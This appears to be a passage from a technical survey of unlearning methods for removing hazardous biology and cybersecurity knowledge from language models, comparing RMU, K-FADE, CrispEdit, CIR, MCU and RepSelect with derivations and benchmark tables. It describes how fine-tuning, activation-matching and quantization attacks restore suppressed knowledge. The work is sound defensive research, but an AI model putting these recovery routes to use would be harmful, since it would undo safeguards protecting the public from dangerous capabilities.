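REX kept scores lower on all three models, but the comparison favours it. The developer put the hazardous experts back before fine-tuning, so that they could absorb any biology the model relearned, and deleted them again afterwards. Someone who downloads the public model doesn't have those experts. The "after" scores therefore apply to further training by the developer and don't measure how quickly an outsider could restore the knowledge.

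It is also unclear how much of the knowledge moved. On Intern-S2, deleting the new experts lowered accuracy from 79.4% to 64.3%, while deleting the same number of random experts lowered it only to 78.9%. The new experts clearly held something specific, but most of the further drop to 29.6% came from the RMU step, whose effects are easier to reverse.

### Measuring collateral loss

Researchers usually measure collateral loss with MMLU, but its average over 57 subjects can hide severe damage to one of them. Li and colleagues' method kept most of a model's accuracy on college biology and college computer science but greatly reduced it on virology and computer security, the subjects closest to the target. Ten biology and health subjects make up 15% of MMLU questions but accounted for 57% to 75% of the drop caused by REX.

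MMLU also misses damage to abilities that multiple-choice questions don't use. When Jin and colleagues used gradient difference to try to remove cybersecurity knowledge from Qwen3.5, the model's MMLU score fell only from 82.4% to 78.6%, and it did about as well as before on two other multiple-choice tests. But its score on mathematical word problems, which it had to solve step by step in writing, fell from 85.8% to zero.

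Perplexity, or the average loss behind it, can catch broad damage of this kind. In Xiao and colleagues' biology test, RMU raised the loss on WikiText by 30% and lowered MMLU from 65.1% to 45.5%, so the low WMDP score partly reflected general damage to the model. But average loss can stay the same when an edit improves some predictions and worsens others.

KL divergence from the original model avoids this problem because it counts any change in the predicted probabilities, including improvements. Sondej and colleagues stop each method when its average KL divergence on 128 passages of WikiText passes 0.01, so that they compare methods at similar amounts of damage. They found this measure less noisy than the loss, and it rose almost steadily during unlearning. Because it is an average, however, a model could reach 0.01 by changing every prediction slightly, or by changing one prediction in a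 thousand by a KL divergence of 10, which would mean it had almost stopped producing the original answer there.

Wikipedia articles contain few laboratory protocols or long computer programs, so a KL limit on WikiText does little to protect a model's ability to help with either. The limit also favours methods that use curvature measured on similar text, because those methods try to keep an approximation of the same divergence low. A good score shows that the approximation worked on that kind of text, but only tests on other material can show what else the edit damaged.

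The most informative tests use harmless material closely related to the knowledge being removed. O'Brien and colleagues report scores on high school and college biology separately from the rest of MMLU. They exclude virology and medical genetics from both groups because these subjects overlap with WMDP, so neither score covers the subjects where hazardous and useful knowledge are hardest to separate. Doctors and vaccine researchers would probably notice a loss in those subjects first.

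Some loss in nearby subjects is unavoidable. When Shilov and colleagues removed only biology articles from the training data, the model also became worse at predicting articles on medicine, chemistry and earth science, since knowing biology helps with those subjects. A fair test would therefore compare three models: the unlearned model, one that never learned the target, and the original. If the first two are equally worse than the original at medicine, the loss comes from the choice of what to forget, and a more precise edit would not prevent it.

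## Gauss-Newton unlearning of hazardous knowledge: K-FADE and CrispEdit

RMU protects ordinary text with a penalty that it recalculates on small batches during training. K-FADE (K-FAC for Distribution Erasure), which McKinney and colleagues designed to unlearn material such as hazardous biology, instead measures curvature on thousands of retained sequences before each change to the weights and uses the result to shape that change. *CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of measurement mainly to correct facts.

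Merullo and colleagues used curvature to choose what to delete, removing whatever lay along the flat directions. K-FADE instead uses the gradient on a forget set to determine what to remove, and uses curvature on the retain set to find where the weights can move without disturbing anything else.

### Deriving the step

Let L_F be the average loss on the forget set, g its gradient, and G the Gauss-Newton Hessian on the retain set. The aim is to find a weight change δ that raises L_F as much as possible while keeping the average KL divergence on the retain set below a small limit. For small changes,

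L_F(θ + δ) ≈ L_F(θ) + gᵀδ

KL on the retain set ≈ ½δᵀGδ

The divergence has no slope term because it is zero at the starting weights and can't go below zero. So the problem is to maximize gᵀδ while holding δᵀGδ at a fixed value ε². With a Lagrange multiplier μ, the solution has to satisfy g = μGδ, and the limit then fixes μ:

δ = ε G⁻¹g / √(gᵀG⁻¹g)

With damping and a step size η, the update is

θ + η(G + λI)⁻¹∇L_F(θ)

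This is the Newton removal step for influence functions, with the curvature measured only on the retain set. The derivation here also covers stand-in forget texts that the model never trained on.

The full procedure is:

1. Split the forget set into K equal parts.
2. Fit K-FAC or EK-FAC to the retain set at the current weights.
3. Average the forget gradient over one part to get g.
4. Compute r = (G + λI)⁻¹g. In the curvature basis, this means dividing each coefficient of the gradient by its curvature plus λ.
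5. Add αr/√(gᵀr) to the weights, where α is a chosen step size.
6. Return to step 2 with the next part.

The square root in step 5 keeps the expected change in the model's outputs about the same at every step. If the curvature estimate were exact, one step would raise the average divergence on the retain set by at most α²/2. McKinney and colleagues found that the square root made repeated steps more stable and let them adjust the damping without retuning the step size.

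Damping limits how far the weights move along nearly flat directions. Suppose two directions have curvatures of 10⁻¹² and 10⁻¹⁶ and equal forget gradients. Without damping, the weights would move 10,000 times as far along the flatter direction. With λ = 10⁻¹⁴, the value used for hazardous knowledge, they move 100 times as far.

McKinney and colleagues also got better results on hazardous text, especially over many steps, with the margin loss log((1 − p)/p) than with the cross-entropy loss −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the next token in a forget text. The cross-entropy gradient is (1 − p) times the margin gradient, so a token that the model predicts with 99% confidence counts for only a hundredth as much under cross-entropy. Such tokens are often the ones the model knows best, which an unlearning method most needs to change.

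### Results on hazardous knowledge

McKinney and colleagues applied eight steps to Zephyr-7B. The first four used the biology papers supplied with WMDP as the forget set and 4,000 Wikitext passages as the retain set. The last four used the cybersecurity forget set and added 4,000 passages of harmless cybersecurity text to the retain set. They changed only the up and down matrices in the MLP blocks of layers 3 to 6, which make up about 6.5% of the model's weights. The experiment ran on one processor.

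They compared K-FADE with RMU and with Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), which trains a model to give harmless, coherent answers on the forget set. For both RMU and ELM, they used edited models published by the methods' developers. MT-Bench is a test in which GPT-4 grades a model's answers out of 10. The last column gives the average KL divergence per token from the original model on answers to 30,000 everyday instructions.

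| Model | Biology (%) | Cybersecurity (%) | MMLU (%) | MT-Bench | KL on instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.3 | 44.7 | 58.4 | 7.20 | 0 |
| ELM | 29.8 | 27.3 | 56.7 | 6.86 | 0.067 |
| RMU | 30.4 | 27.1 | 57.5 | 6.71 | 0.053 |
| K-FADE | 30.1 | 27.7 | 57.2 | 6.91 | 0.029 |

The three methods suppressed the hazardous answers about equally well, with differences smaller than the standard errors. RMU and K-FADE also scored too closely on MMLU to tell apart. K-FADE's clear advantage is that it changed ordinary answers less, with a 95% interval for the KL divergence of 0.024 to 0.035, compared with 0.044 to 0.061 for RMU.

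K-FADE limits KL divergence, which gives it an advantage on a test that measures KL divergence. But it measured curvature on encyclopedia articles and cybersecurity text, so its protection carried over to instructions, a different kind of writing.

The averages don't show how the damage was distributed across answers. ELM changed nearly every answer a little, while RMU and K-FADE barely changed most answers but severely damaged a few. K-FADE changed the ordinary answers less than RMU did. When asked to describe how a virus enters a host cell, the model edited with K-FADE produced a string of word fragments, with a divergence of 17.8 per token. It also broke down when asked to compare two short DNA sequences and when asked to summarize a finding about a peptide. RMU's worst failures included summaries of short passages about smallpox, Ebola and the coronavirus, and ELM's were on simple computer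 programs.

If one answer in a thousand had a divergence of 17, it would add 0.017 to the average, more than half of K-FADE's total. Much of the measured side effects may therefore come from knowledge of ordinary biology that the edit destroyed along with its target. McKinney and colleagues attribute the pattern to the forget set of virology papers, and note that K-FADE's damage is concentrated in cell biology, virology and genetics more than in particular diseases.

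The retain set for the biology steps contained no dedicated collection of ordinary biology. With RMU, text close to the target could reteach the model what it had unlearned. K-FADE avoids this because it never trains on its retain set, so harmless biology papers could be added to test whether the curvature matrices separate dangerous biology from ordinary biology. A biology score that still fell would show that they do. If the score stayed up, the two kinds of biology probably share most of their directions.

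### Comparison with retraining on TOFU

TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning) lets researchers compare an unlearned model with one that never saw the forget set. The forget set here covers 5% or 10% of the benchmark's invented authors.

The benchmark's forget quality score is the p-value of a statistical test comparing the two models' truth ratios. For each question about a forgotten author, the truth ratio is the length-adjusted probability of similar but wrong answers divided by that of the right answer. A score near 0 means the models clearly differ, while a score near 1 means the test found no difference. Model utility combines nine measures of what the model should still know.

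McKinney and colleagues took a single K-FADE step on Llama 2 7B. The table shows results for the 10% forget set. Overlap measures how much wording the model's answer shares with the correct answer, up to a maximum of 1. SimNPO is a version of gradient ascent that keeps the forget loss from rising without limit. SOUL is an unlearning method that uses a diagonal estimate of curvature.

| Method | Forget quality | Model utility | Overlap, forgotten authors | Overlap, retained authors |
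|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.98 |
| Gradient ascent | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Gradient difference | 0.0003 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| SimNPO | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| SOUL | 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.58 | 0.02 | 0.45 |
| K-FADE | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.52 |

K-FADE was the only method for which the test did not detect a difference from retraining, and its overall utility was close to the retrained model's. But the last column shows that its overlap with the answers about the retained authors was only 0.52, while the retrained model reproduced them almost perfectly. Some of that gap may be rewording. Still, the curvature in this experiment was computed from those same authors to protect what the model knew about them, and the step did considerable damage to it anyway. This is probably because a single step large enough to remove 10% of the authors is too large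 for the quadratic estimate of the divergence to be accurate.

Forget quality is also a poor measure of what the model writes. When asked to name a geology author from Karachi, the original model answered "Hina Ameen", while the retrained model and the model edited with K-FADE each generated a different made-up name. When asked which genre Hina Ameen writes in, the retrained model answered "horror", but the K-FADE model repeated fragments of her name. The K-FADE model came from the 5% test, where its forget quality was 0.87. The truth ratio compares the probabilities of prepared answers, so it can fail to detect that a model no longer writes sentences.

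### Diagonal curvature and K-FAC

SOUL's forget quality is lower in this comparison than its developers reported because they used a different measure, whereas TOFU scores a method by its similarity to a retrained model. On questions about forgotten authors, the SOUL model answered in Cyrillic and other stray characters, unlike a retrained model. In preliminary tests on WMDP, SOUL also lost more MMLU accuracy than RMU or ELM at the same biology score.

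SOUL and K-FADE differ in more than their curvature estimates, so McKinney and colleagues ran a test that varied only the estimate, taking one step on Phi-1.5, a smaller model, with the 10% forget set. K-FAC and EK-FAC did about equally well. A diagonal estimate could also reach high forget quality, but only by changing outputs on the retain set much more and losing considerable utility. Fitting EK-FAC to the forget and retain sets together made the edit less specific, because the curvature then protected some of what the step was meant to remove.

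A diagonal approximation of G does worse because it treats each weight separately. Suppose ordinary text depends only on w₁ + w₂, so that changing the weights by δ₁ and δ₂ raises its loss by ½(δ₁ + δ₂)², and the forget gradient is (1, 0). The diagonal entries of G are both 1, so a diagonal method raises only w₁. Raising it by 1 increases the forget loss by about 1 and the loss on ordinary text by 0.5. With damping of 0.01, the full matrix raises w₁ by 1 and lowers w₂ by 0.99, which keeps the sum almost constant. The forget loss rises by the same amount, but the loss on ordinary text rises by only 0.00005. Selective synaptic dampening, which also uses a diagonal estimate, did poorly on WMDP. K-FADE reaches a far lower biology score with much less damage to MMLU, which suggests that scoring weights one at a time was at least part of the problem.

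### Computing cost

Fitting EK-FAC to all the retained authors took about as long as retraining the model on them. Using K-FAC or fitting EK-FAC to a smaller sample was faster and reduced quality only slightly. With 900 samples, EK-FAC took about as long as SimNPO's ten passes over the forget set. For knowledge learned in pretraining, fitting would take a far smaller fraction of the retraining time, since retraining would mean training the whole model from scratch.

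A developer can also store the curvature and reuse it for later unlearning requests or to try different step sizes and damping. This works best with a single step, but the WMDP experiment took eight steps and remeasured the curvature at each one.

McKinney and colleagues timed the curvature fit on models of 0.5 to 14 billion weights. The time grew roughly in proportion to model size, except for the step of finding the eigenvectors. The time for that step grows with the cube of a layer's width, so it took longer on the 7-billion-weight model, which has fewer but wider layers, than on the 14-billion-weight one.

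### After 200 steps of further training

McKinney and colleagues then fine-tuned the edited models for 200 steps, with a batch size of eight, on Wikitext, non-hazardous biology papers, or a small part of the biology forget set. Nearly all the biology accuracy returned. Even Wikitext restored the models edited with RMU and ELM to their original scores. K-FADE resisted fine-tuning on Wikitext best, but not fine-tuning on papers related to the forgotten subject.

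K-FADE probably resists retraining on Wikitext because of the directions in which it changes the weights. If the curvature on Wikitext is close to zero in some direction, the gradients from Wikitext are small there too, so training on that text does little to push the weights back. Biology papers do produce gradients in those directions.

The harmless papers amounted to at most 1,600 sequences, which could hardly have taught the model most of the subject from scratch. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiments, models trained on filtered data resisted learning it for 10,000 steps of further training, even on threat-related papers. K-FADE evidently suppressed the knowledge but left most of it in the weights.

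The derivation gives no reason to expect K-FADE to remove the facts themselves. K-FADE tries to raise the forget loss with the least damage to knowledge the model should keep. If only virology uses the weights that recognize the subject, while all of biology shares the weights that recall its facts, K-FADE can do the least damage by disrupting recognition and leaving the facts in place.

### Re-applying the stored update

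The damage from further training is partly reversible if the developer keeps a copy of the update. After fine-tuning, the developer adds it again:

new weights = fine-tuned weights + (unlearned weights − original weights)

This lowered biology accuracy again, even in models that had trained on the forget set. K-FADE's update worked considerably better than those from RMU and ELM. Applying it takes almost no compute because it requires no new gradient or curvature calculations.

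*Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* reports that models keep the shape of their loss on harmful content after fine-tuning, regardless of the fine-tuning method, which may explain why an old update still works. Its method computes a new step for the fine-tuned model, using influence functions and second-order optimization to raise the loss on harmful inputs while preserving performance on the new task. This takes more work than adding a stored update, but it can adjust to whatever the fine-tuning changed.

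Re-applying the update helps a company that keeps its weights private but lets customers fine-tune the model through an online service, or a developer who continues to train its own model. It doesn't protect a model whose weights are public, because an attacker who has recovered the knowledge has no reason to remove it again. The test was short. A longer fine-tuning job would move the weights further from where they were when the developer calculated the update, and a customer who knew about the procedure might choose training data to counteract it.

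### CrispEdit's constraint and projector

CrispEdit starts from a similar problem. It lowers the loss on a set of edits, such as questions with new answers, while limiting any change on a set of ordinary text. A limit on the rise in loss would be simple only if training had reached a minimum, since otherwise the loss also has a slope. Ikram and colleagues avoid that assumption by limiting a Bregman divergence. For one example with loss ℓ, this is

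D = ℓ(new outputs) − ℓ(old outputs) − ∇ℓ(old outputs) · (new outputs − old outputs)

The last term subtracts the change the slope alone would predict. D and its slope are therefore zero at the original weights, no matter how long the model was trained. The second derivative of D there is exactly the Gauss-Newton Hessian. For the usual language-model loss, D is again the KL divergence, so CrispEdit and K-FADE limit the same quantity.

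They enforce the limit differently. K-FADE divides the gradient by the curvature. CrispEdit blocks the sharpest directions, which together account for a chosen share of the total curvature, and leaves the gradient unchanged in the rest. For a weight matrix whose edit loss has gradient Q, it keeps

projected gradient = sum of (uᵢᵀQvⱼ) uᵢvⱼᵀ over pairs with λᵢμⱼ below the threshold

where uᵢ and vⱼ are K-FAC's eigenvectors and λᵢ and μⱼ their eigenvalues, as in Merullo and colleagues' edit. They removed the flat components of the weights, while CrispEdit removes the sharp components of the change. It never builds the full projection matrix, which would be as large as the exact Fisher block. For a matrix with 4,000 inputs and 11,000 outputs, it stores only the two sets of eigenvectors and one on-off value per weight, or about 181 million numbers.

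To compare the two methods, suppose the retain loss has curvatures of 100, 1 and 0.01 in three directions and the gradient is (1, 1, 1). The table shows the direction of each step and the predicted change in the target loss when the step is scaled so that it increases the retain loss by 0.005.

| Method | Direction of the step | Change in target loss |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | (1, 1, 1) | 0.030 |
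| Inverse curvature, no damping | (0.01, 1, 100) | 1.005 |
| Inverse curvature, damping of 1 | (0.01, 0.5, 0.99) | 0.289 |
| Projection, flattest direction only | (0, 0, 1) | 1.000 |
| Projection, two flattest directions | (0, 1, 1) | 0.199 |

The undamped inverse is best by construction, but the strictest projection nearly matches it because both move almost entirely along the flattest direction. Too much damping or too loose a threshold spoils the result by letting the weights move along the middle direction. All of these steps do little when the target depends only on the sharpest direction. If the gradient were (1, 0, 0), the inverse could raise the target's loss by only 0.01 for the same damage to retained capabilities, and neither projection would raise it.

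### AlphaEdit and the results on facts

AlphaEdit, an earlier editing method, allows a change ΔW to a layer only if ΔWa = 0 for every input a recorded on the text to be protected. Ikram and colleagues prove that any such change has zero curvature, because it leaves the layer's outputs, and therefore the model's predictions, the same on that text. The reverse isn't true, because a change might alter a layer's outputs without affecting the predictions. In K-FAC's terms, AlphaEdit uses only the inputs, in A, while CrispEdit also uses the output gradients, in G. CrispEdit therefore allows changes in more directions.

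The proof covers only changes that have no effect at all. With varied text there may be few such changes, so both methods have to tolerate small effects, and the proof doesn't show which then does better. Ikram and colleagues argue that AlphaEdit has so few changes to choose from that it needs a very loose tolerance to make its edits work, and that this is why it damages the model.

CrispEdit first tested the idea on a network small enough to compute its exact Hessian. The network was trained to read handwritten digits and then to classify pictures of clothing. K-FAC and EK-FAC preserved its ability to read digits about as well as the exact Gauss-Newton Hessian did, and all three did better than projections based on inputs alone.

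The main test made 3,000 changes to the answers of Llama 3 8B. The curvature was estimated from Wikipedia text, and the edits changed the down-projection matrices in five layers. The table gives percentage scores on one set of questions. Another model judged the edited model's free-form answers.

| Method | Gives new answer | Same, question reworded | MMLU | GSM8K | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
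| Original | 2.1 | 1.7 | 69.5 | 73.5 | |
| Fine-tuning, no projection | 46.8 | 43.1 | 69.3 | 50.0 | 5 min |
| Fine-tuning of one chosen layer | 69.5 | 59.7 | 69.5 | 75.5 | 22 min |
| AlphaEdit | 70.1 | 60.6 | 52.7 | 45.5 | 7 h 19 min |
| CrispEdit | 80.5 | 69.0 | 69.5 | 76.0 | 4 min |

Fine-tuning without the projection cut the model's score on mathematical word problems by a third, while fine-tuning with it did not lower the score. The edits also worked better with the projection, apparently because the model fine-tuned without it often repeated its new answer instead of stopping. This is good evidence that using curvature measured on ordinary text to constrain an edit limits the damage. Merullo and colleagues sharply reduced arithmetic scores by deleting flat directions, so the result also shows that a model can change along these directions without losing the skills that depend on them,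 provided the change is aimed at something else.

On another set of facts, however, when the prompt contained only the question, models edited with CrispEdit gave the new answer 28.4% of the time, compared with 73.9% for AlphaEdit. In a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, one set of CrispEdit edits lowered the score on an instruction-following test from 48.3% to 32.8%. Each general test used only 200 questions, so differences of two or three points mean little.

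The projection preserved the general scores about as well with curvature from 100 samples as with curvature from 100,000, but protected them much less with ten. A hundred samples can't include many rare skills, though. Blocking more directions made the edits less effective. When the blocked share of curvature rose from 70% to 99%, success on the first set of questions fell from 80.5% to 37.8%.

Ikram and colleagues also adapted the method to edits that arrive over time. After each batch, they add its curvature to a running average to keep later edits from undoing earlier ones. A developer who keeps finding new hazards in a model could use the same technique to protect previous removals, although Ikram and colleagues tested it only on facts.

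### CrispEdit and safety unlearning

The February 2026 version of *CrispEdit* lists editing out harmful output as future work, and the abstract on the ICLR 2026 site mentions only standard editing benchmarks. The ICML 2026 abstract adds "safety unlearning tasks" and reports that general abilities fell by less than 1% on average across datasets. It gives no separate figures for unlearning, so it doesn't show how much hazardous knowledge an attacker could still extract from the model.

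The accompanying summary for general readers describes teaching a model to abstain from questions about information it should not share. This fits CrispEdit's design well, since each edit requires a new answer and that answer can be a refusal. But a model can learn to refuse a question without losing the answer. Like K-FADE, CrispEdit also steers its changes into directions that ordinary text barely uses, so the obvious test of whether the answer can be recovered would be to train the model briefly on related biology papers.

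## Unlearning confined to low-variance directions: CIR, MCU and RepSelect

K-FADE changes a model mainly in directions that Wikipedia text barely uses, but nearly all the biology knowledge it had suppressed came back within 200 steps of further training. Three other methods, CIR, MCU and RepSelect, also limit their changes to little-used directions, and much less of the suppressed knowledge comes back. This is probably because they use different text than K-FADE does to decide which directions are little used.

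### What ordinary unlearning changes

An unlearning method can make a model less likely to complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris" by weakening the link between the country and the city, but also by weakening the model's representation of the word "capital" or its tendency to predict a name after "is". Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, compared the weight changes that would unlearn different facts in a small model, Llama 3.2 1B. The changes for the Paris fact and for the fact that Madrid is the capital of Spain had a cosine similarity of 0.84, so unlearning one fact would do a lot of damage to the other. The similarity between the Paris fact and facts such as "salt contains sodium" was about 0.1. Between the English version of the Paris fact and its translations, it was 0.54 for German but only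 0.16 for Russian, so unlearning a fact in English might leave it available in another language.

Sondej and Yang think relearning works because of this overlap. Unlearning facts about viruses also damages the model's general knowledge of biology, and an attacker who trains the model on biology texts repairs that shared part, even if the texts never mention the unlearned facts.

Two later studies looked for this pattern inside larger models using principal components, which are directions ordered by how much a model's activations vary along them across a set of texts. Xiao and colleagues recorded the outputs of the MLP blocks in Llama 3.1 8B before unlearning, after unlearning and after relearning. Unlearning changed the leading components most, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that change, but much less of the change along minor components. Sondej and colleagues measured how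 much of each weight update within the leading components they examined fell in the top 50. The share was 34% for a fine-tuning attack, 33% to 41% for four ordinary unlearning methods, and about 6% for RepSelect.

These measurements show that unlearning and relearning use the same directions, but they are weaker evidence that the minor components hold the hazardous facts. In one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the top ten components accounted for 19.3% of the variance on hazardous biology facts and 4.5% of the variance on biology web pages, a ratio of 4.3. For components 300 to 400, the shares were 5.0% and 3.6%, a ratio of 1.4. A ratio test like the one in selective synaptic dampening would therefore select the top components as most specific to the hazardous text.

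The reason to avoid the leading components is that changing them would do more harm to the model's performance on other text, because that harm depends on the absolute variance on that text. Each of the top ten components accounts for about 12 times as much variance on the web pages as each of the last hundred. Sondej and colleagues also list the sentences that most strongly activate particular components. Leading components respond to broad themes, while minor ones often respond to specific laboratory details. But one minor component in another model, Qwen3 8B, responded strongly to a sentence saying that the whooping cough germ is a bacterium, a fact that is neither obscure nor hazardous.

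### How variance relates to curvature

K-FAC computes its matrices A and G from a weight matrix's inputs a and output gradients g. The principal components of the inputs are the eigenvectors of A when A is computed with the mean input subtracted, so removing high-variance directions from the inputs and output gradients also removes most high-curvature weight changes.

A direction with large variance still has zero curvature if later layers don't use it. MCU uses only activations, so, like AlphaEdit, it doesn't account for this.

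CIR filters inputs and output gradients separately, while K-FAC multiplies the eigenvalues of their covariance matrices, A and G. Suppose A has eigenvalues 100 and 1, and G has eigenvalues 1 and 0.001. The four pairs then have curvatures of 100, 1, 0.1 and 0.001. Removing the top direction on each side leaves only the flattest pair. This blocks the pair with curvature 0.1, which combines a very common input direction with an output direction that hardly affects the loss. A cutoff on curvature, like CrispEdit's, could keep that pair.

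The gradients also differ, since K-FAC's G uses next tokens sampled from the model, whereas CIR's gradients come from its unlearning loss on the forget set. Xiao and colleagues show that if CIR's filters line up with the leading eigenvectors of A and G on the attacker's data, every direction CIR leaves open has a curvature no higher than the product of A's and G's largest remaining eigenvalues. This result does not require CIR to compute any curvature.

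### CIR

CIR works as follows:

1. Run the forget set through the model and record a and g for each MLP weight matrix at every token.
2. Find the mean and the leading principal components of each.
3. Subtract from every a its part along the mean and 24 components, and from every g its part along the mean and 36 components.
4. Build the weight update from the products of what remains.
5. Recompute the components after each pass over the forget set.

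Sondej and Yang also tried protecting other facts by blocking individual weights. In an example with the Paris fact, the disruption to another fact was 33% as large as the intended effect. Blocking whole rows and columns of the weight matrix reduced this to 5%, because the damage ran along rows and columns. This is more evidence that scoring weights one at a time misses much of the structure. Projecting out directions goes further than blocking rows and columns.

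CIR can use any unlearning loss. Sondej and Yang first tried losses on the model's predictions. The best of these stopped the model from recalling an answer but not from recognizing it in a multiple-choice list. They then used a loss called MLP Breaking, which pushes each MLP block's output on hazardous text until it is at right angles to the original output:

loss = max(0, new output · original output) / average squared length of the original outputs

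The CIR experiments used Llama 3.1 8B and a set of 112 biology facts and 165 cybersecurity facts, with three short sentences for each fact. Unlearning stopped when the loss on WikiText had risen by 0.1%. To simulate an attack, the model was then retrained on 80% of the facts for 100 passes and tested on the other 20%. CIR lowered accuracy after the attack by 80 times as much as the best baseline for biology and 30 times as much for cybersecurity, even though the baselines were allowed to raise the WikiText loss by 3%. These ratios are large mostly because the baselines barely lowered accuracy. Accuracy can't fall by more than 100 points, so the best baseline for biology must have lowered it by about a point or less.

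CIR also depended on training with ordinary biology text to keep its activations unchanged. Without that step, biology accuracy after the attack was 51%.

Sondej and Yang conclude from 50 unlearning runs that unlearning is usually reversible if it happens after the loss on retained text has risen by 0.1%, and that unlearning before that point lasts. They found the 0.1% threshold by trial and error, as the highest value for which the pattern held, so it needs testing on new runs. RepSelect is close to a counterexample, because allowing it to do more damage made its unlearning more resistant to relearning.

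### MCU and the recovery formula

Xiao and colleagues explain why changes along minor components last by asking how fast training can reverse them. Suppose unlearning has moved the weights a distance d along a direction in which the attacker's loss is ½λd². Each step of gradient descent, with step size η, multiplies d by (1 − ηλ). After T steps, about e^(−ηλT) of the distance remains. Replacing the curvature λ with the variance σ² of the activations gives their formula:

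share recovered ≈ 1 − exp(−cσ²T)

where c is a constant. If cσ² is 0.1 for a leading component and 0.001 for a minor one, 50 steps of training recover 99% of the change in the leading component and 5% in the minor one. After 1,000 steps, the minor component has recovered 63%.

The formula by itself therefore predicts a delay. Xiao and colleagues add that minor components vary between examples in ways that have little to do with the topic, so the attacker's gradients along them mostly cancel and more training on related facts may not help. They derive both results from a linear approximation to the network, which becomes less accurate as the weights move further. The formula also describes activations, but an attacker only needs the right answers, which a model might give again without returning to its old activations.

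MCU applies this idea to the loss. It removes the mean and the leading components from the model's activations before computing an existing loss, such as RMU's or MLP Breaking's. CIR filters the weight update instead, so the two can be combined. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B as the average probability, in percent, that the model gives the right option on held-out questions.

| Method | Cyber, unlearned | Cyber, relearned | Biology, unlearned | Biology, relearned |
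|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 | 26.7 | 49.8 |
| RMU + MCU | 28.8 | 53.9 | 28.0 | 48.7 |
| RMU + CIR | 28.0 | 50.5 | 27.9 | 47.6 |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 31.7 | 43.3 | 32.2 | 39.5 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 | 55.8 | 29.9 | 58.8 |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 26.0 | 52.0 | 29.1 | 57.5 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 | 22.1 | 29.7 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9 | 31.6 | 22.8 | 26.4 |

The original model scored 57.6 on cybersecurity and 64.0 on biology. MCU alone made little difference. Adding CIR to MLP Breaking had by far the largest effect, and because a different group ran this experiment, it is an outside test of CIR. With all three combined, MMLU fell only slightly, from 65.1% to 64.7% after unlearning cybersecurity and to 64.5% after unlearning biology.

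A control experiment supports the choice of directions. Xiao and colleagues removed 32 directions from the cybersecurity loss, on top of MLP Breaking and CIR. The score after relearning was 31.6% when they removed the leading 32 directions, 36.9% when they removed the next 32, and 37.6% when they removed 32 random ones, which was about the same as removing none. MCU also kept its advantage when they compared models with equal scores before the attack.

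The biology results are less certain. The held-out fifth of the biology set has about 29 questions, so MCU's gain of 3.3 points over CIR amounts to about one question. Removing the leading components but not the mean raised the score after relearning to 35.4%, worse than CIR alone. Xiao and colleagues also chose the number of components partly based on scores after relearning, which makes the final results somewhat optimistic.

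In a second attack, the attacker trains the unlearned model to reproduce the original model's activations. This raised the cybersecurity score from 25.8% to 28.7% after unlearning with MCU and CIR together, and from 19.1% to 35.8% after unlearning with CIR alone. The test is useful for finding hidden traces of the removed knowledge, but a real attacker who had the original model wouldn't need to repair the unlearned one.

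### RepSelect

RepSelect keeps CIR's two-sided filter but shrinks the leading directions instead of deleting them, and it updates the model's weights only once. It first trains an adapter, a small removable set of extra weights, on the forget set so that the model shows the unwanted behaviour more clearly. With the adapter in place, it sums the gradient over the whole forget set to get a matrix Q for each MLP weight matrix. It then filters Q, discards the adapter and applies the update.

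The filter uses the singular value decomposition of Q, the sum of sᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ with the singular values sᵢ in decreasing order. RepSelect takes the top 512. On each side of Q, it multiplies the part along direction i by

s_min / sᵢ

where s_min is the smallest of the 512. If the singular values were 100, 10 and 1, the multipliers would be 0.01, 0.1 and 1. Since the filter acts on both sides, the three parts of Q end up with sizes 0.01, 0.1 and 1, so the order is reversed and the part that dominated the gradient has become the smallest.

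Sondej and colleagues compared RepSelect with five other methods on three models and five datasets: hazardous biology, cybersecurity, facts about real people, and two unwanted tendencies, flattery and encouraging cruelty to animals. They stopped each method when the model's predictions on WikiText had changed by the same average amount. They measured the probability per token of the right answer or, for the two tendencies, of the harmful response. After a fine-tuning attack on separate examples, the drop in this probability from the original model was 4 to 40 times as large with RepSelect as with the best other method. The median across the 15 combinations of model and dataset was 10 times.

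The table shows Llama 3.1 8B's answer probabilities, in percent, for hazardous biology. Negative preference optimization (NPO) trains the model to treat the forget text as answers to avoid.

| Attack | Original model | NPO | RepSelect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0 | 13.7 | 2.0 |
| Training on other hazardous facts | 16.8 | 14.8 | 3.8 |
| Training on biology web pages | 16.6 | 14.2 | 2.1 |
| Training on WikiText | 16.3 | 13.7 | 2.0 |
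| Rounding weights to 4 bits | 14.7 | 14.0 | 1.9 |

After the strongest attack, the probability is still 13.0 points lower with RepSelect and 2.0 points lower with NPO, a ratio of 6.5. But NPO had lowered it by only 2.3 points before any attack, because it reached the damage limit so early. Much of RepSelect's advantage on hazardous knowledge therefore comes from unlearning more for the same amount of damage. On cruelty to animals, by contrast, several other methods unlearned well at first, but the attack reversed almost all of their unlearning.

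Raising the damage limit a hundredfold did not change the ranking. RepSelect's answer probability after the attack fell from 7.7% at the strictest limit to 0.5% at the loosest, while every other method stayed above 11%. At the loosest limit, though, RepSelect's MMLU score fell from 71.3% to 49.4%. At the limit used for the main tests, MMLU fell only slightly, from 64.0% to 63.8% in Llama, from 78.8% to 78.7% in Qwen3.5 9B and from 49.7% to 49.5% in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. These three comparisons used a different way of running the exam.

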